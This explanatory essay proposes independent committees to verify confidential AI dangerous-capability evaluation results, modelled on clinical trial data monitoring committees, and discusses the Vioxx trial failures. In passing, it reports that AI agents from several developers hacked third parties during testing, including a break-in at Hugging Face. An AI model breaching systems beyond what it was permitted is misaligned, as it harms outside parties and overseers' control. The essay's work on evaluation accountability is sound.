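# Independent committees that verify confidential AI evaluation results

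## Why are some AI evaluation transcripts kept secret, and what is lost?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build the most capable models (developers) run many evaluations themselves and invite outside evaluators to run others. Some, called dangerous capability evaluations, test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers summarise the results in public model reports, also called system cards, and rely on those results when they argue that a model is safe enough to release.

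Outsiders usually cannot check those summaries because the records behind them are secret. One possible remedy is a verification committee, a small group of independent experts who would read the records in confidence and tell the public whether the reported result is true. The idea comes from medicine, where many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee (also called a data and safety monitoring board). This committee reviews confidential results during the trial and advises the sponsor, the company or institution that runs and pays for the trial.

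A transcript is the record of a single test run: the prompts, everything the model wrote, its use of tools, and any human replies. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools, extra training or computing time. Without enough elicitation, a model that can do a task gets the same low score as one that cannot. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will take further precautions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy it had studied for the first edition, in August 2024, used such thresholds.

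In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its new model attempted a weapons-related test 2,000 times and failed every time. It concludes that the model is below its threshold and releases the model without publishing any transcripts.

At face value this is strong evidence. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^2000, which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 0.15%. So a reader who accepts the number can be fairly confident that the model succeeds less than once in about 670 tries, on that test and under those conditions. But the reader has to take the developer's word for what counted as a failure, what the conditions were, and whether there were only 2,000 runs.

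### Reasons to withhold a transcript

A developer may have a good reason to publish nothing. A transcript from a weapons test contains the question, which can point a reader toward a promising route, and the model's answer, which can include correct steps even if the attempt failed overall. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, accept that publishing some details could help malicious users, and advise developers to omit them. METR, then called ARC Evals, warned on a web page about its *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that publishing its methods in full could also make it easier to develop harmful capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold their detailed accounts of how someone might use a model for chemical, biological,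 radiological or nuclear harm. They expect developers to become more secretive about safeguards too, because describing a safeguard helps people break it.

Whether the need for secrecy fades depends on the subject. A trick for getting round one model's safeguards loses most of its value when the developer retires the model, and a software flaw matters much less after everyone has patched it. Biology can't be patched this way, so a working protocol for a dangerous biological agent will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

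Another reason for secrecy is to keep the test useful. Developers train models on public text, so a published question and its answer can end up in the training data of a later model, which may then pass from memory. Once evaluators have replaced the test with a harder one and nobody still wants to use it, they lose little by publishing the old questions, unless the questions themselves are hazardous.

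Some transcripts are kept secret to protect the privacy of human participants. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent from a randomised trial with human participants, scanned all 17,930 conversational turns for direct identifiers and found none. The researchers still kept the verbatim transcripts within their team and quoted the conversations only in paraphrase, because people had mentioned schools, employers and the first names of friends and family. Deleting names from a transcript therefore doesn't make it anonymous. Waiting to release a transcript doesn't help much either, because participants will still have a stake in what they said, and better tools for matching text to people could make an old transcript easier to identify. These concerns don't apply to a weapons test that a model takes alone, but they apply fully to tests of manipulation, which study the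 model's conversation with a person.

The remaining reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. A transcript can reveal how a developer prompts its models, what tools it has built, and how good an unreleased model is. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including anything the tester created or discovered by using them. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The same excerpt makes an exception for academic work based on the publicly released version of the technology, but expressly excludes results from versions that were never released. This particularly affects tests of dangerous capabilities, because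 OpenAI gave biosafety and cybersecurity testers models both with and without safety mitigations, and the public doesn't get the versions without them.

The commercial reason for secrecy probably weakens fastest, since rivals catch up and models go out of date. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a company can use the same confidentiality clause to protect a clever prompt or to hide an embarrassing result.

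A developer that keeps transcripts secret for a reason that expires could publish them once it has expired. The invented developer can't do this if its 2,000 transcripts are hazardous because of the biology in them, since they will never be safe to release. In that case, either somebody outside the company reads them in confidence or nobody outside reads them at all.

### What the reader can no longer check

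The 2,000 failures depend on the judgment of whoever or whatever graded the answers. Another AI model often grades long written answers, and a faulty grader can produce 2,000 zeros as easily as a weak test-taker can. It might, for example, mark down every answer that comes in an unexpected format. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the graders, report how far human graders agreed with one another, and say whether anyone compared an automatic grader with humans. Those disclosures would help, but they would still be the developer's own account. With the transcripts, a sceptic could check the grading independently by regrading fifty answers in an afternoon.

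Tests also change without much notice. McCaslin and colleagues cite ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory procedures, which OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended for its o3 model. OpenAI reasonably wanted a harder, more realistic test, but a reader can't interpret the new score without knowing exactly what changed.

Elicitation is even harder to judge from a summary. Most tests count a refusal as a failure, so if the invented developer ran its test with all safeguards switched on, the 2,000 failures might be 2,000 refusals. Readers would then learn very little about what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. With the transcripts, they could check for refusals in minutes. Among the selective practices that McCaslin and colleagues describe is reporting results only from models with safeguards already applied, so that the models look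 less dangerous than they may turn out to be.

A developer may also leave some runs out of its report. Suppose it reports no successes in 2,000 attempts, but it made 2,040 and threw out 40 as technical faults. If five of those 40 were successes, the true rate is about one in 400 instead of zero, which is a very different finding for some weapons. Publishing the 2,000 transcripts would only partly help, since a reader would have to spot gaps in the numbering or the dates. The computer's log of every run would settle the question, but developers have even less reason to publish that.

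Confidential results can be wrong even when the evaluators are honest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for experiments on how AI affects human performance, cites a finding that roughly a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors in fields that require authors to share their data and code. People found those errors because they could check the data and code. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors in work that outsiders never see.

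*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) also reports a null result but, unlike the invented case, includes the details readers need to judge it. Novices attempted laboratory tasks for eight weeks, some with access to AI models and some with only the internet. Access to AI did not significantly improve completion of the core sequence of tasks. But the paper also reports that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and that so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It discloses that the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, though before they knew who had been in which group. Readers can see from these details that the trial is weak evidence of safety, as the paper more or less concedes. The 2,000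 failures in the invented case look far more conclusive, and readers have no way to tell whether they should discount them.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) had already objected that aggregate scores and lack of access to results limit understanding. The problem became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked third parties during testing. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares these disclosures with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, reported in the same weeks, which came with proofs that anyone competent could check. Taylor calls the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry", and proposes public, standardised testing tools as the remedy. That seems right for much AI testing, but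 such tools aren't enough when the transcript itself would be dangerous to publish.

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the public learned of the incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, the companies the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Legal reporting rules helped less than one might have hoped. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Grading errors may be harder to discover than break-ins, because a wrongly graded weapons test has no victim to notice it, at least until someone misuses the model.

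### What a committee would do, and what already exists

In the invented case, a verification committee would receive all the transcripts and logs showing how many runs took place. Its members would regrade a sample, check whether the model was trying or refusing, and compare the version tested with the version released. The committee would keep the transcripts secret but publish a short statement of whether the records support all, part or none of the claim, and of what it could not check.

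Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use the data monitoring committee itself in dangerous capability testing, and no working example has turned up. Anyone who wants such a committee has to assemble it from existing parts.

The closest published proposal to an independent verification committee is a short recommendation by McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies on their standard. They recommend that developers give details too hazardous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the model report. This covers most of what a committee would do, although the statement would appear in the developer's own document.

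Brundage and colleagues want much broader audits, in which independent auditors with deep access to a company's confidential information examine its safety practices as a whole and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Checking one reported result is a smaller job, close to what the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls a "confirmatory assessment", in which outsiders examine how a developer carried out its own tests and whether its conclusions hold up. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues for trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about advanced AI, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2026)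 supports a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would license Independent Verification Organizations.

Outsiders have also read evaluation transcripts in confidence. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them toward dangerous abilities before release. Repeating that work would have been very expensive, so OpenAI invited outside assessors to review it, and over several weeks shared its methods and its evaluation transcripts, which it calls "rollouts". The assessors' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. METR has also carried out confidential reviews. But OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. A committee working under those terms could need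 the developer's permission to report that a result was false.

AI research already uses some of the oversight methods of clinical trials. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board, which a stricter design might not allow. A separate committee of three, who did not know which participants had used AI, decided who had followed the protocol closely enough to be included in one of the analyses. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, the protocol for a trial with heart surgery patients, includes a true data and safety monitoring board. The board will meet when enrolment reaches 25%, 50% and 75% to review the chatbot's errors, including any failure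 to raise an alarm in the 48 hours before a serious complication. Its job is to protect the patients in the trial, and it has not been asked to certify a company's claim to the public.

Other proposals for committees focus more on making decisions than on establishing facts. Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, examined the choices a company faces in setting up such a board, including whether its decisions should be binding. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a board, possibly of outside experts, to rule on how a company uses its unreleased models internally, and cautions that such a board is only as good as its protection from being overruled or disbanded. METR's early oversight committee had no legal power over METR but, unlike OpenAI's assessors, had permission to publicly criticise the organisation that appointed it.

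## How does a clinical trial's data monitoring committee work?

In a blinded clinical trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment and who the alternative, such as a placebo. This keeps their hopes and suspicions from affecting the results. A doctor who knew that the new treatment was doing well so far might recruit different patients, or watch them differently. Similarly, the sponsor may need to change the trial partway through, and if it has seen the early results, nobody can be sure that they didn't influence the change.

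But a trial can last for years, and someone has to notice if the treatment is harming people. The doctors often can't tell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, gives the example of a diabetes drug in its main guidance on these committees, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so no doctor can tell whether the drug caused a particular one. Someone can detect any harm only by comparing the number of heart attacks in each group, which requires knowing who got the drug. A data monitoring committee is a small group of people who have this information and no other role in the trial.

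In the early days of clinical trials, the investigators or the funder typically monitored the results themselves, as Ellenberg recounts in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012). They often stopped the trial as soon as the difference looked statistically significant, which made false positives more likely. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of medical research, proposed formal committees with outside experts, because people who had designed and run a trial might not judge its early results objectively. Drug companies mostly adopted the idea from the 1990s onward. US rules still require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who haven't given consent, but FDA recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness.

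FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) was written to replace its 2006 guidance, but in the summer of 2026 FDA still listed it as a draft that was not in effect. Neither document is binding. The other standard reference is a British paper, the DAMOCLES Study Group's *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees* (2005), which found that committees varied widely and had little guidance on how to operate, and proposed a model charter. DAMOCLES's *Charter for DMCs* (2019) is a later version that trial organisers can fill in.

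### One review from start to finish

Before each meeting, a statistician splits the trial's data by treatment group and writes a report for the committee. The report has an open part, with figures for the trial as a whole, such as recruitment and dropout rates, and a closed part that compares the groups. The closed tables commonly label the groups A and B, and members receive the key separately, so a lost copy reveals less. DAMOCLES suggests sending the report at least two weeks before the meeting.

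In the open session, the committee meets the lead investigators and often the sponsor. These people know the trial best and can explain why data are arriving late or pass on news from related trials. The group discusses only the open part of the report.

Everyone then leaves except the members and the statistician, and the closed session begins. The committee sees data on deaths, side effects and signs of benefit in each group. Sponsors haven't always left the room. At an FDA workshop, a speaker described a trial of HA-1A, a sepsis treatment, in which the company's vice president for research and development sat in on the closed session and saw the interim data. Government funders have stayed too. Staff of the US heart institute took full part in monitoring the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials. According to Ellenberg, they refused to let the members confer alone and at times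 pressed them about what to recommend. The institute has since changed its policy to allow private sessions.

Some committees start with a closed session instead. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) reports that an expert panel from universities, government and industry favoured this order. Starting with a closed session makes clear that the committee is in charge of the meeting and lets members agree on their questions before they hear from the people running the trial.

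The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, and it usually recommends continuing. When it recommends a change, the reason is normally safety. For example, the investigators might lower the dose, exclude patients who seem to be at particular risk, or tell participants about a newly discovered danger. FDA doesn't want the committee to redesign the trial in other ways, such as by picking a new main outcome, because its members have seen the results.

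The monitoring committee sends its recommendation to the sponsor, or to a steering committee that acts for the sponsor, and reveals as little as possible. If nothing needs to change, FDA considers one sentence enough: "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." DAMOCLES advises against routinely reporting how members voted, since a split vote would hint at the state of the data. When the monitoring committee asks for a change, it should release only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the decision. If the sponsor and the monitoring committee seriously disagree, DAMOCLES suggests a joint meeting, possibly chaired by an outside expert, and accepts that the monitoring committee will often have to reveal confidential data there.

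The committee keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions. The closed minutes summarise the comparison between the groups and the reasons for the recommendation, and they normally stay within the committee until the trial ends. FDA may then request them, along with the electronic data behind each interim analysis, which it advises sponsors to archive. Members therefore know that a regulator may later check their reasoning against the data they saw.

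### Members and charter

A committee can have as few as three members under the FDA guidance. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), a British report, puts the common range at three to eight. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who understands repeated analysis of accumulating data. The committee for a risky trial may also need an ethicist, and some committees include a person with the disease, or a close relative of one, who isn't taking part in the trial. FDA's 2024 draft also suggests considering expertise in informatics and technology.

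The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members, so FDA describes independence as a matter of degree. Apart from that fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, and the 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. The DAMOCLES disclosure form also covers less obvious ties, such as a career built on the product, a strong prior belief in the treatment, or emotional involvement in the trial. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people who know the subject, so organisers have to judge which ties matter. They don't always judge well. For example, the chair of the committee for one important trial of the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have significant financial links to its manufacturer.

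The charter fixes the committee's procedures before anyone sees results, so that nobody can later suspect the members of adjusting them to suit the data. In its 2024 draft, FDA recommends that every charter state the committee's purpose, the questions it should address and the recommendations open to it. The charter should also cover:

- how the sponsor chooses, checks, replaces or removes members, and how it tells FDA if it disbands the committee
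- when the committee meets, who may attend each session, how many members must be present, and who keeps the minutes
- which interim analyses the committee will see, and when
- who prepares the unblinded data, who else may see them, and how everyone else stays blinded

DAMOCLES covers many of the same topics and adds some practical ones. Under its example charter, a member who misses three meetings is replaced. It also addresses when members may talk about their work, giving 12 months after publication of the main results as an example.

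Charters can be too detailed. Fleming and colleagues complain that they have become long and legalistic, and that some limit the number of meetings or confine the committee to safety data. A committee that can't call an extra meeting or ask for another table is less independent, even if the sponsor has screened its members carefully. The panel wanted charters to set out principles and the committee to share the lead in drafting them.

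### Stopping rules

Looking at results several times creates a statistical problem. At each look, the statistician can compare the groups by calculating *z*, the difference between them divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). If the treatment does nothing, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so a trial with a single analysis at the end conventionally treats a value outside that range as significant.

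Now suppose the committee looks four times, after each quarter of the data, and stops the trial the first time *z* passes 1.96 in either direction. A useless drug then has four chances to cross that threshold by luck. If each test used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Each look includes all the earlier data, so the real figure is lower, at about 13%, but that is still more than double the intended rate. The simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* gave similar results, with false-positive rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four.

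The usual solution is to require stronger evidence at the early looks. The widely used O'Brien-Fleming method makes the cut-off inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data collected, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes. For four evenly spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the cut-off at look *k* is about 2.024 × √(4/*k*).

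The table applies these cut-offs to a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, in which a fifth of the placebo patients die. The last two columns give the largest number of deaths in the drug group at which the committee could still stop the trial and declare a benefit.

| Look | Patients per group | Deaths on placebo | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off | Most deaths on the drug, O'Brien–Fleming | Most deaths on the drug, 1.96 every time |
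|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 50 | 4.05 | 18 | 33 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 2.86 | 66 | 76 |
| 3 | 750 | 150 | 2.34 | 115 | 120 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 200 | 2.02 | 165 | 166 |

At the first look, the drug would have to cut deaths by almost two thirds to justify stopping. At the final analysis, the three earlier looks change the threshold by only one death. Much of the method's appeal is that the committee can stop early for a very large benefit, with almost no loss to a trial that runs to the end.

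*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three other rules for a trial with five looks. Pocock's rule requires a *p*-value below about 0.016 at every look, while O'Brien–Fleming is very strict at first and ends at about 0.04. A trial that finished with a *p*-value of 0.03 would succeed under O'Brien–Fleming but fail under Pocock, which is a good reason to choose the rule before seeing any data. Peto's rule requires a *p*-value below 0.001 at every look except the last, which uses the ordinary 0.05.

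Committees treat these cut-offs as guidelines. A drug might cross the cut-off for benefit just as a worrying side effect appears, in which case the members may want more data. DAMOCLES asks them to record their reasons for disregarding a guideline. Ellenberg doesn't accept doubt that the effect can be so large as a good reason, because members with that doubt should have asked for a tougher cut-off at the start. Stopping for benefit before the cut-off is reached is worse than continuing past it, because the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and they can also stop a trial for futility if it has little chance of showing a benefit.

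Statisticians still disagree about how readily to stop a trial early because the treatment appears to work. Trials that stop early tend to overstate how well a treatment works, since they stop when the results look unusually good, and doctors may not trust a small trial enough to change how they treat patients. Defenders of early stopping reply that the bias is small and correctable, and that it is hard to justify giving patients a placebo for another year to get a more precise estimate of how many lives the drug saves.

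### The independent statistician

Specialists have argued for years about who should prepare the unblinded tables. The job traditionally went to the trial's main statistician, who helped design the trial and can answer the committee's questions better than anyone else. The DAMOCLES template still gives it to the trial statistician.

A problem arises when the organisers want to change the trial and their statistician has seen the data so far. In Ellenberg's example, a drug trial measures improvement in heart failure, and then another study reports that a related drug helps people live longer without doing much for heart failure. The organisers consider making survival their main outcome. If their statistician knows that survival looks good in their own data, outsiders may wonder whether the statistician would have quietly discouraged the change had it looked bad. Even if the statistician doesn't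 disclose the results, an opinion on the design or a facial expression might reveal something about them.

Many trials now use two statisticians, one to help run the trial and another to analyse the interim data for the committee, but the second may not know the trial well enough to notice anything odd. Ellenberg describes a compromise in which the main statistician reports to the committee as before, and a new statistician who hasn't seen the data takes over only if the organisers are considering a change to the design.

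In 2006 FDA acknowledged that the traditional arrangement had "worked well, for the most part", but thought that an outside statistician might protect a trial best, especially a trial meant to give definitive evidence that a drug works. Its 2024 draft is firmer and recommends a statistician who is independent of both the sponsor and the committee. Opinion seems to be settling in favor of this, with good reason. A change of outcome is rare, but when it happens nobody can undo the suspicion it creates.

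Outside statisticians have their own conflicts of interest. Some work for an organisation that also manages the trial's data and sites, and Fleming and colleagues report a concern that such an organisation would lose business if the committee stopped the trial. Fleming and colleagues also want the statistician to have all the trial data from the start, not just the data needed for the planned tables. If the statistician has to ask the sponsor for more, the sponsor can infer from the request what the committee is worried about.

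### Training, liability and access to unblinded data

The same panel cited an unpublished survey in which only 8% of committee members said they had been trained for the job, while nearly all thought training would have helped. The panel recommended courses and apprenticeships, in which a newcomer with relevant expertise serves alongside an experienced member.

Members also risk lawsuits from patients who believe the committee should have prevented their injuries or from investors who lost money when a trial stopped. Cases are rare and hard to count, partly because the parties settle them confidentially. Most of the panel wanted sponsors to cover members' legal costs and damages unless a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Some participants worried that full protection would encourage reckless decisions. The panel considered several contract terms unacceptable, including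 clauses that make members protect the sponsor against claims, or that protect members only if they use the sponsor's lawyers. Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees, since a company's lawyers must put the company first. She doubts, however, that insurers have enough information to price it.

The panel was clear that the committee should see everything, with the real treatment names, throughout the trial. It thought that labeling the groups only as A and B was counterproductive and possibly dangerous, though some people argue that this makes members more objective. FDA agrees with the panel, explaining that side effects can reveal which group got the drug. To prevent this, a statistician would have to use different codes for side effects and for benefits, and members could then no longer weigh one against the other. Committees also need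 to know which way a trend points, because they should act sooner on signs that a new drug is harmful than on equally strong signs that it works.

The panel's advice comes from people with experience of hundreds of trials, but eight drug and device companies paid for the meeting through registration fees. Ellenberg co-wrote the paper, so her agreement with it isn't independent support.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

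A verification committee for AI would start from a weaker position than a trial's data monitoring committee. In a well-run trial, the committee sees the comparison before the sponsor does, so the sponsor has little opportunity to make the results look better. In the invented case, the developer has had all 2,000 transcripts from the beginning and has already decided what to claim about them. The committee would see the evidence last and would have to find out whether it was complete.

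Trial committees also keep results secret for a different reason. A leak of interim results could spoil the trial, as happened with the weight-loss drug Contrave. That risk ends with the trial, so the investigators can then publish the results, and in time the committee members can explain what they did. A transcript containing hazardous information about weapons remains dangerous to release, so an AI committee might never be able to show the public why it reached its conclusion.

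Trial committees also advise the sponsor and don't certify anything to the public. A recommendation to continue is deliberately bland and doesn't mean that the drug works or even looks promising. An AI committee would need to say as much as it safely could, because its main purpose would be to make a public statement. Medicine offers little precedent for this. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa, 2009) examined 110 published trials involving children or adolescents. Of the 89 reports that mentioned a committee, none gave all the details the reviewers looked for, such as who the members were, whether they were independent and what they monitored. Of the 32 trials that stopped early, 22 didn't report a stopping guideline set in advance. The current reporting standards in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* ask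 authors to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines, but that account still comes from the people who ran the trial.

It isn't clear what trial committee members should do if they think the sponsor is misleading the public. Their confidentiality agreements usually last well beyond the end of the trial. Fleming and colleagues mention that such cases have occurred and that people have considered some form of mediation, but offer no answer. This would be the central case for an AI committee, whose job is to check a developer's public claim.

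A trial's organisers choose its main outcome, or endpoint, before it starts. They also fix the number of looks in advance, and the cut-offs in the table are valid only because they do. AI evaluators, by contrast, can often change the prompts, the tools or the grading after seeing some results, and may have good reasons to. Stopping rules mainly guard against a false success, which is the error that would benefit a drug company. The invented developer would benefit from a false failure, which weak elicitation can produce and which no cut-off for *z* protects against.

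Finally, a drug company that wants to sell its product has to submit its evidence to a regulator, which can ask for the committee's closed minutes and the data behind them. This gives the regulator a chance to catch anything the committee missed. In the invented case, the developer has already released its model, and no one is due to review the transcripts later.

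## How have trial committees failed?

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older arthritis drugs can cause ulcers and dangerous bleeding, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Its VIGOR trial, which ran from January 1999 to March 2000, compared Vioxx with one of those older drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

Vioxx protected the stomach. In a review for the FDA, *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, Li counts 56 Vioxx patients with a confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed, against 121 on naproxen. But the Vioxx patients had more heart attacks and other serious problems caused by blood clots. After specialists checked each case, the count was 45 on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen, according to the slide *VIGOR Serious CV thrombotic events Three Different Endpoints*. Twenty-two patients on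 Vioxx died, and 15 on naproxen.

### VIGOR: a committee that saw the harm

VIGOR's monitoring committee had five members, none of them a cardiologist. During the trial, they saw the gap in serious side effects between the two groups widen. At their last meeting, in December 1999, they decided that the heart problems weren't bad enough to stop the trial. The US broadcaster NPR revealed these details in June 2006, drawing partly on Merck documents. Health Care Renewal's blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006) quotes much of NPR's report.

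The committee told NPR that it couldn't determine whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them. This was a fair question because VIGOR had no placebo group, although Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University pointed out that there was no evidence for a protective effect of naproxen. Merck had a large stake in the answer, since a drug that merely lacks a benefit is easier to sell than one that causes heart attacks. Under either explanation, patients ran a higher risk of a heart attack on Vioxx than on naproxen. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes an FDA reviewer who concluded that, on cardiovascular safety, naproxen "would be the preferred drug".

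Still, it wasn't clear that the committee should have stopped the trial. By the end, the Vioxx group had 26 more serious clotting events than the naproxen group, but 21 fewer of the most serious stomach events. Chance could easily explain the difference in deaths. The committee had also seen only part of the data in December. The experts who told NPR that the trial should have stopped early already knew that Merck had withdrawn the drug.

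The trial's written plan gave the committee little guidance on heart attacks. It included an O'Brien–Fleming type of stopping rule only for stomach events, and Li describes no such rule for heart attacks. At the one planned interim analysis, 20 Vioxx patients and 46 naproxen patients had had a stomach event, and the *p*-value of 0.002 was below the cut-off of 0.0059 for declaring a benefit. The plan also listed side effects for detailed analysis, including high blood pressure, kidney problems and heart failure, but not heart attacks. If it had set a cut-off for cardiovascular harm before the first patient enrolled, the committee would have had to consider whether Vioxx was causing such harm, and a cardiologist could have helped it decide.

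A Merck employee also attended every committee meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said that her presence didn't stifle discussion. Deborah Shapiro, a senior biostatistician at Merck, saw the unblinded data too. She testified in 2005 that nobody had known the treatment groups "except me and the data safety monitoring board". Her testimony is quoted from *Deposition Testimony of Deborah Shapiro*, an excerpt published by Kline & Specter, a law firm that was suing Merck.

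The same testimony shows why an insider with access creates suspicion. Around the end of 1999, when most of VIGOR was over, Merck removed 21 kinds of medical event, including congestive heart failure, from the list that specialists should check for blood clots. Shapiro first said she believed the change came before the trial. After being shown the dated document, she said the trial was still blinded when Merck made the change. She also said the deleted events hadn't been turning up cases worth checking. Her later explanation may be true, but someone at Merck had seen the results by group, so outsiders have to take the company's word that those results didn't influence the list. An independent statistician and a closed session without the sponsor's staff would have removed both problems.

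The committee let the trial continue but asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. The committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, so Merck offered to count only the problems reported up to a date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. That cut-off left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group.

Merck's paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported heart attacks in 0.4% of Vioxx patients and 0.1% of naproxen patients. Including all 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group would have raised the first figure to 0.5%. Berman points out that the paper also reversed the comparison between the drugs. For stomach problems it gave the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but for heart attacks it gave the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx. Readers therefore saw a relative risk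 of 0.2 instead of almost five. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted the reversed ratio, because the problem was in how it was presented. The journal's editors didn't publish a formal warning about inaccurate data in the paper until Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen's *Expression of Concern* in December 2005.

Weinblatt and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after accepting the cut-off date, while some patients were still taking their assigned drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He wrote to NPR that he had always used his independent medical judgment, and that he deeply resented the suggestion of a conflict because the committee "had completed its task". Its formal meetings were over, but if a sponsor can offer a member paid work as soon as they end, the member has a reason not to annoy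 the sponsor beforehand. A ban on new payments until the main results are published would remove that reason, or at least postpone the reward.

Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he hadn't advised or spoken for Merck while on the committee. He then checked his records and found that he had given talks for the company in the summer of 1999, which he said he had forgotten. A member can fill out a disclosure form honestly and still get it wrong, so someone should compare it with the sponsor's payment records.

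### Protocol 078: no committee at all

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could delay or slow Alzheimer's disease. In one trial, protocol 078, 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment took Vioxx or a placebo. A smaller trial, protocol 091, enrolled people who probably or possibly had Alzheimer's already. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) reconstructs what happened from documents that emerged in lawsuits over Vioxx. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck, but the paper relies heavily on Merck's own memos and data.

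In April 2001, a Merck statistician compared deaths in the two trials and found 34 on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, the death rate on Vioxx was about three times as high (hazard ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). In July, Merck sent FDA a safety report in which it counted 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo and concluded that the deaths did not indicate a specific increased risk.

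The two sets of numbers came from the same trials, but Merck had used different rules for deciding which deaths to count.

| | Vioxx, internal analysis | Placebo, internal analysis | Vioxx, report to FDA | Placebo, report to FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Protocol 078 | 21 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Both trials | 34 | 12 | 29 | 17 |

The internal analysis included people who had stopped taking their assigned treatment. For protocol 078, the report to FDA left out deaths more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, which removed six deaths from the Vioxx count and none from the placebo count. Patients often stop taking a drug because they feel ill, so a rule like this can hide the drug's harm. For protocol 091, the report included the three months after the trial ended, which added five deaths to the placebo count and one to the Vioxx count. Either rule might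 be defensible alone, but together they removed most of the difference in deaths between Vioxx and placebo.

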